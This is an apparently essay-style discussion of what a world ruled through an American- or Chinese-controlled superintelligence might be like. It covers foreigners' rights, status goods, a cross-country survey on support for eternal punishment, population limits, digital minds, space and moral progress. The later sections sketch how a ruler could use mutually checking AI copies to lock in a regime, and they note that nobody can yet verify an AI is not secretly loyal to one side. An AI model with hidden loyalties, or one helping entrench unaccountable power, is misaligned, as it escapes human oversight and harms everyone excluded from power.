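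Democracies ban harmless things too. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) warn in *No Easy Eutopia* that a broadly liberal society might forbid the most valuable experiences available because they seemed unnatural, much as nearly every country bans most recreational drugs. But voters can change their minds, as Americans did when they repealed Prohibition after thirteen years. People under an unelected ruler would have to wait for him to see the mistake.

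### A citizen of neither power

Tomás B., who started that discussion in 2025 and is neither American nor Chinese, asked why he should expect an AI aligned with American interests to be better for him than one aligned with Chinese interests. He also asked what it would mean to align an AI with "Confucianism" or with the American Constitution, and what a non-citizen's life would be like under each.

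The US Constitution alone would not protect him much. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under it, so an AI that followed it perfectly could still ignore him. His treatment would depend on what Americans or Chinese people wanted for foreigners.

One American assured him that Americans are generous, since they created Wikipedia and give it away. He wants an elected world parliament and thinks many Americans would support it, while the Communist Party never would. Another participant was less reassured. He thinks many Americans believe they know what is good for other people, and calls for a Manhattan Project for AI remind him of calls for global domination.

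A powerful government can also punish foreigners for their opinions. In the comments on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, its author imagines Washington using AI to automatically sanction people who oppose the US government. Washington has already sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court and Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert on the Palestinian territories. Sanctions can cut people off from their banks, and would do much more harm if everyone lived on payments from an American system. China also pursues critics abroad. In 2023 the Hong Kong police offered rewards of HK$1 million each for the arrest of activists living overseas.

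An Indonesian sociology student gives an older example in the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about people who are certain they are right and will use any violence against their enemies. The United States promoted liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone, but it supported the anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million Indonesians. A co-author of the essay replied that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but that it violated its own principles, hid its actions from the public and later released the documents. He contrasted this with China, which still prints Mao on its banknotes.

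The reply gives Americans a reason to trust their institutions, but it gives a weaker one to Indonesians, who could not vote for the politicians responsible and learned the details decades later. A government with no rivals might also face less pressure to release such documents.

Some people outside the United States and China fear that the winner would forbid other countries to build a superintelligence, and that its own would be strong enough to enforce the ban forever. Unlike the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which limits weapons, this ban could limit invention in general. A scientist in Nairobi might have free food and excellent medicine but still need permission from Washington or Beijing to build a powerful computer or launch a spacecraft.

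Smaller countries might accept such a ban in return for money and promises. Ukraine made a similar bargain in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A country that had given up advanced AI would have even less power to make the winner keep its promises.

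This fear depends on the winner keeping its monopoly, which is doubtful if rivals are only months behind. Some limits may also be necessary, since anyone free to build a superintelligence could lose control of it. The limits would be much less oppressive if they also bound the winner and if other countries could vote to change them.

### Status and the best places

Everyone could have a beautiful house, but they couldn't all live on the same beach. Economists call a home on that beach a positional good, because its value depends on other people not having one. Althaus, who works on the risks of fanaticism, agrees that contests for status could become more common as other kinds of scarcity disappear.

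People could avoid some of these contests by building artificial islands, visiting perfect virtual copies of famous places, or taking up hobbies with few competitors. Holy places are harder to replace. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of Jerusalem's Temple Mount, which is the holiest site in Judaism and also the site of the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest in Islam. Building a copy of the Temple Mount would not settle the dispute over it.

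The ruler would have to distribute whatever remained scarce, such as houses on the best beaches. A lottery would treat everyone equally, but he could also reward loyalty, as governments do now with good flats. For most people, how he allocated these things would matter less than freedom or safety, because someone who lost the lottery for the best beach would still have a beautiful house elsewhere.

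### Punishment and the exception for sadists

Scott Alexander claims that almost any ruler would let people live well, but he makes an exception for sadists. Sadists are rare, but the exception matters because superintelligence would make cruelty as easy as generosity. A torturer today needs guards and prisons, and his victims eventually die. A superintelligence could keep people, or digital minds created for the purpose, alive and suffering for as long as its owner wanted.

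Even a small chance of such a ruler could outweigh a lot of abundance. Suppose a rival's victory is worth 0.95 under a decent ruler and −10 under one who tortures people on a vast scale. A 2% chance of the cruel ruler lowers the average to 0.73, and a 3% chance lowers it to 0.62. If this chance differed by one percentage point between the two countries, the difference would therefore matter, but nobody knows how to measure a difference that small.

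Some people who aren't sadists would also inflict terrible pain because they think it is just. For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They asked whether people agreed with three statements:

- If hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
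- We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.
- If I could create such a system, I would.

They also asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserves to suffer forever. The first question had eleven answers, from "Not at all" to "Forever". To count as a consistent supporter of a statement, a person had to agree with it, choose "Forever" and name a share of at least 1%.

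The researchers analysed answers from only 1,084 people, about a third of those they had asked. They left out anyone who failed either of two attention checks, didn't say they had answered honestly or gave an impossible age. They also left out people whose answers contradicted each other, such as someone who said 80% of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60% deserves endless pain.

In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of people consistently supported the statement about creating hell, compared with 19–25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Across such statements, one of the researchers later gave ranges of about 16–19% for China and 10–14% for the United States.

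The Chinese figures are probably less reliable than the American ones. The researchers recruited Americans and Britons through one online service and everyone else through another, so some of the difference may come from the services. Neither sample represents its country. Before the exclusions, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserves endless pain. Afterwards that figure fell to 10%, which led one reader to suspect that many Chinese participants had answered carelessly and that some careless answers remained. The translations could also have changed what the questions meant.

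Random clicking alone can't explain the results, because someone who chose every answer at random would count as a consistent supporter of a given statement only about 4% of the time. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar, though slightly less harsh, results. But some participants may have used the questions to express how much they hate evil, without meaning that anyone should build such a place. Many also answered inconsistently. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with creating hell, but only about 10.5% also gave the other two answers.

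The survey is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese ruler would be crueller than an American one, particularly since neither would be a randomly chosen citizen. It is better evidence that the exception for sadists is too narrow. Support for creating hell correlated only weakly (0.25) with a measure of sadism, so many supporters were probably not unusually sadistic. A ruler with a superintelligence might be able to act on such a view with very little effort.

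Ordinary laws could become crueller too. More than 50,000 people in American prisons are serving life without parole. If medicine stopped ageing, their sentences could last for centuries unless someone changed the law. China executes more people than any other country, and its ruler would have to decide whether to keep executing people when he could prevent nearly all crime by other means.

### Children, animals and digital minds

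Abundance doesn't last if the population grows without limit. If output grew 10,000-fold and then stopped growing, a population that doubled every 25 years would bring average income back to today's level after about 330 years. Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated brains that may have experiences, could multiply much faster. If their number doubled every month and each was entitled to a full share of output, average income would be back at today's level in little more than a year.

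So a ruler who guaranteed everyone a good income would eventually have to limit how many people or digital minds could claim it. China and the United States have both abused this kind of power. China limited most couples to one or two children from about 1980 until 2021, and for much of that time it used forced abortions to enforce the limit. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century because officials considered them unfit to have children.

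A population limit that treats everyone equally could still be a terrible mistake. As Moorhouse and MacAskill explain, some philosophers judge a population by the sum of its members' wellbeing, so a small, very happy population would miss most of the wellbeing that was possible. More wealth can't settle their disagreement with others who count only wellbeing above some minimum level and may prefer fewer, better lives.

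Abundance wouldn't necessarily help animals either. People keep tens of billions of them in miserable conditions each year, although many people could afford to eat something else. Cheap artificial meat might end this without anyone changing their moral views. But some people would insist on real meat, and the ruler would have to decide whether to let them have it.

Digital minds could far outnumber humans and animals. A government might let their owners use and delete them like any other software. If those minds can suffer, or if owning them is wrong in itself, this could be the greatest injustice in history. Giving them full rights could also go wrong, because they would soon outvote everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that biased AI advisers might encourage the convenient view that digital minds are only tools.

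It is hard to say which country would do better. Western countries have larger animal-rights movements, and some have banned the smallest cages for hens. But the main American animal welfare law excludes animals raised for food, and neither government recognises rights for digital minds.

### The use of space

The first people to settle other star systems might claim nearly everything humanity could ever reach. If they could keep what they claimed, a few companies or governments might own most of it. Dividing it equally would give everyone a share, but Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that some people would waste their share or use it for something harmful.

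The ruler would also have to decide whether to settle space at all. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave other planets as nature reserves, while someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would consider this a tragic waste. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both China and the United States have joined, forbids countries from claiming territory in space. It contains much less about what companies may take from space, and a ruler with no rivals could ignore the treaty anyway.

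### A pleasant future without moral progress

The essay that compared Chinese and American charity also tries to estimate how good a future run by the Chinese Communist Party would be. Its writer, who isn't American, expects most people in that future to live fairly well. He or she predicts somewhat less repression and argues that a superintelligence could plan an economy without disasters like the Great Leap Forward, which caused China's great famine. Central planning has usually failed because no office can gather and use as much information as a market, but a superintelligence might be able to.

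More disturbingly, the essay says that most people in the far future would be culturally Han Chinese, because the government would assimilate minorities or exclude them from its programmes for space and digital minds. Few people would then belong to a persecuted minority, so today's persecution would hardly affect the total happiness of trillions of future people. The essay calls that persecution deeply tragic and says the future looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity or rights for their own sake.

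Even on the writer's own terms, such a future could lose most of its possible value because moral progress might stop. Over the past few centuries, many people came to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. The writer thinks most of these changes began in the West, where people were freer to argue for unpopular ideas. The writer also expects the best future to depend on ideas that seem strange today, and a Party that permits only its own doctrine might never find them. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is far more liberal, which suggests that the obstacle is the Party rather than Chinese values.

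The claim about the West depends partly on which examples one chooses. The Chinese philosopher Mozi argued for equal concern for strangers in the fifth century BC, and Western countries also produced Nazism and the Atlantic slave trade. But the argument requires only the weaker claim that free societies find their mistakes more easily, and the example of Taiwan supports that.

One commenter objected that belief in eternal punishment is also more prominent in the West. A researcher replied that, in the survey, Chinese participants were more likely to support it. The commenter also doubted that Western democracy would survive advanced AI, wherever the AI was first built, and thought Western groups might break away to form self-sufficient colonies with enormous computing power and their own rules. Some of those colonies could be horrific. The commenter considered both futures extremely risky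 but leaned, if anything, towards the Chinese one.

Commenters also disagreed about markets. One thought the future economy might be too complicated for any central planner, so independent businesses would survive. Someone replied that copies of the same AI might run every business, because copies with shared goals waste less effort on conflict. The economy could then have millions of decision-makers who rarely disagree.

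Moorhouse and MacAskill think most of a future's value could be lost even without a dictator. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" with no war and little animal suffering, where a hundred billion happy people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Such a world could still be tiny compared with what was possible, or its people could misunderstand what makes life good. They might not notice, just as many people in slave-owning societies saw nothing wrong with slavery.

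They define value using gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. They also suggest that value may be more like a product than a sum. If six things matter and a society gets each of them 80% right, it achieves only 26% of the possible value. If it gets five completely right and the sixth 10% right, it achieves 10%.

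Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this way of counting could mean preferring a gamble with a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of a world that seems wonderful. Most people would refuse that gamble, and they could reasonably say that a world full of happy people is good enough. Moorhouse warns, in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren and might be our own world without the pain.

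Anyone who accepts the method has to reconsider how much the winner matters. They might value an American victory at 0.1 and a Chinese one at 0.05, because both would miss most of what was possible. Raising America's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 would justify a relative fall of about 17% in the chance of keeping control, compared with 1.5% for someone who thinks abundance makes the two victories almost equally good. But an agreement that added 0.1 to the value of either victory would more than double their average value, even if each side's chance of winning stayed the same.

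### Why a bad decision might last

Societies have recovered from many moral mistakes because no regime lasted forever. Superintelligence could cause lock-in, where later generations can't change a regime or set of values.

Dictators usually lose control of their plans when they die. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Juan Carlos to continue his regime. Franco died in 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution, partly because Juan Carlos supported the change. An AI successor that reliably followed Franco's instructions would not have supported it.

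An AI doesn't age, and engineers can copy it exactly. A ruler could store copies carrying his instructions in thousands of places and have them check one another for changes. He could replace the officials and soldiers who might lose faith in him with AI, and use it to watch everyone else for signs of rebellion. If he also controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign country to overtake his or shelter his opponents.

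A regime can last a very long time even if it could fall in any given year. One with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of surviving for a century. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 0.01%, it would have about a 90% chance of surviving for a thousand years.

Lock-in could still fail if the AI gradually misinterprets its instructions or the ruler changes his mind after listening to its advice. But a ruler who is sure he is right may forbid the AI to argue with him. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* doubts that an American president would behave better, because people who reach the top of either system tend to want power.

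### Sharing power before anyone wins

Governments could agree on how to share power before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first. In January 2026 Forethought, the organisation that published *No Easy Eutopia*, released a series of papers on an international project to develop human-level AI. Such a project could give many countries a vote on how to use what it built. A simpler proposal is to divide the resources. MacAskill suggested in 2018 that each of about ten billion people might get a thousand galaxies and be free to trade them.

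Like Tan's proposal to share the prize, these plans would make losing less frightening. People also wouldn't have to agree on what makes a good life. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could use their shares to build a society that is both happy and wise.

To stop the winner from breaking the agreement, both sides would have to build the terms into the AI and be able to check that it wasn't secretly loyal to one of them. Nobody can yet do this reliably. Xi's Global Civilisation Initiative, announced in 2023, urges countries not to impose their values on others, but the US and Chinese governments would each want more from the other than a stated principle.

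Bargaining also works badly with people who refuse to compromise. Nazis and Jews could not have shared a society that satisfied both, because the Nazis wanted there to be no Jews. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider threats a serious weakness of bargaining. Someone could threaten to create something horrible unless they receive a larger share.

A bargain that is fair to the people negotiating it can also be terrible for everyone else. The American Constitution of 1787 was partly a deal between states, and it prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Enslaved people had no say in it. An agreement on superintelligence might likewise harm digital minds without giving them a say, and it might last much longer than twenty years.

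### Serving everyone's considered wishes

Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer a superintelligence that doesn't serve governments. They propose that it act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, an idea they call coherent extrapolated volition. If people still disagreed about basic values, the AI would look for ways of handling the disagreement that they could all accept in principle.

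*Aligned to whom?* recommends aligning the AI to all living humans, because that is the group it considers easiest for people to agree on, though it doesn't claim the group is ideal. Animals and future people would count to the extent that living people would care about them after learning more. The AI would only have to solve enough human problems to avoid a catastrophe. If every builder's AI had the same goal, a government would have less to gain from finishing first.

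This proposal could allow for moral progress better than a fixed list of values. An AI that gave the people of 1700 exactly what they wanted might have preserved slavery, while one that acted on what they would think after hearing from enslaved people and considering all the evidence might have ended it much sooner.

But more knowledge may not improve everyone's values. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* imagines a religious dictator who has tortured and killed thousands of people. The person he wishes to be might be even more devout and less willing to doubt. An AI that served his wishes might protect his beliefs rather than tell him the truth, which is that his life's work was a series of pointless crimes. Some ordinary people also put faith first. In a survey the essay cites, 30% of Americans said they would follow their religion when it conflicted with science.

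Including everyone would give such a dictator only one voice among about eight billion, so his values alone wouldn't decide the outcome. Choosing how the AI imagines people after they have learned more is a harder problem, and somebody has to do it. A believer might say better people would pray more, and a scientist might say they would demand more evidence. Each could design a process that reached the conclusion they already favoured. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to negotiate over that process too, and whichever country was ahead could insist on its own version.
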